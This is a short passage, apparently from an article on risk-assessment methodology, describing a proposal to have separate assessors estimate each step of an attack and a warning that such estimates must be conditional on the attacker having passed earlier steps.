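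Koessler and colleagues also propose asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, to make it harder for a company to produce an artificially low estimate. But Righetti warned his reviewers that splitting an event into many steps can make the final probability too low, because people forget that someone who has passed the earlier steps is probably unusually capable. Each assessor would therefore need to estimate the chance of success for an attacker who has already completed every previous step.
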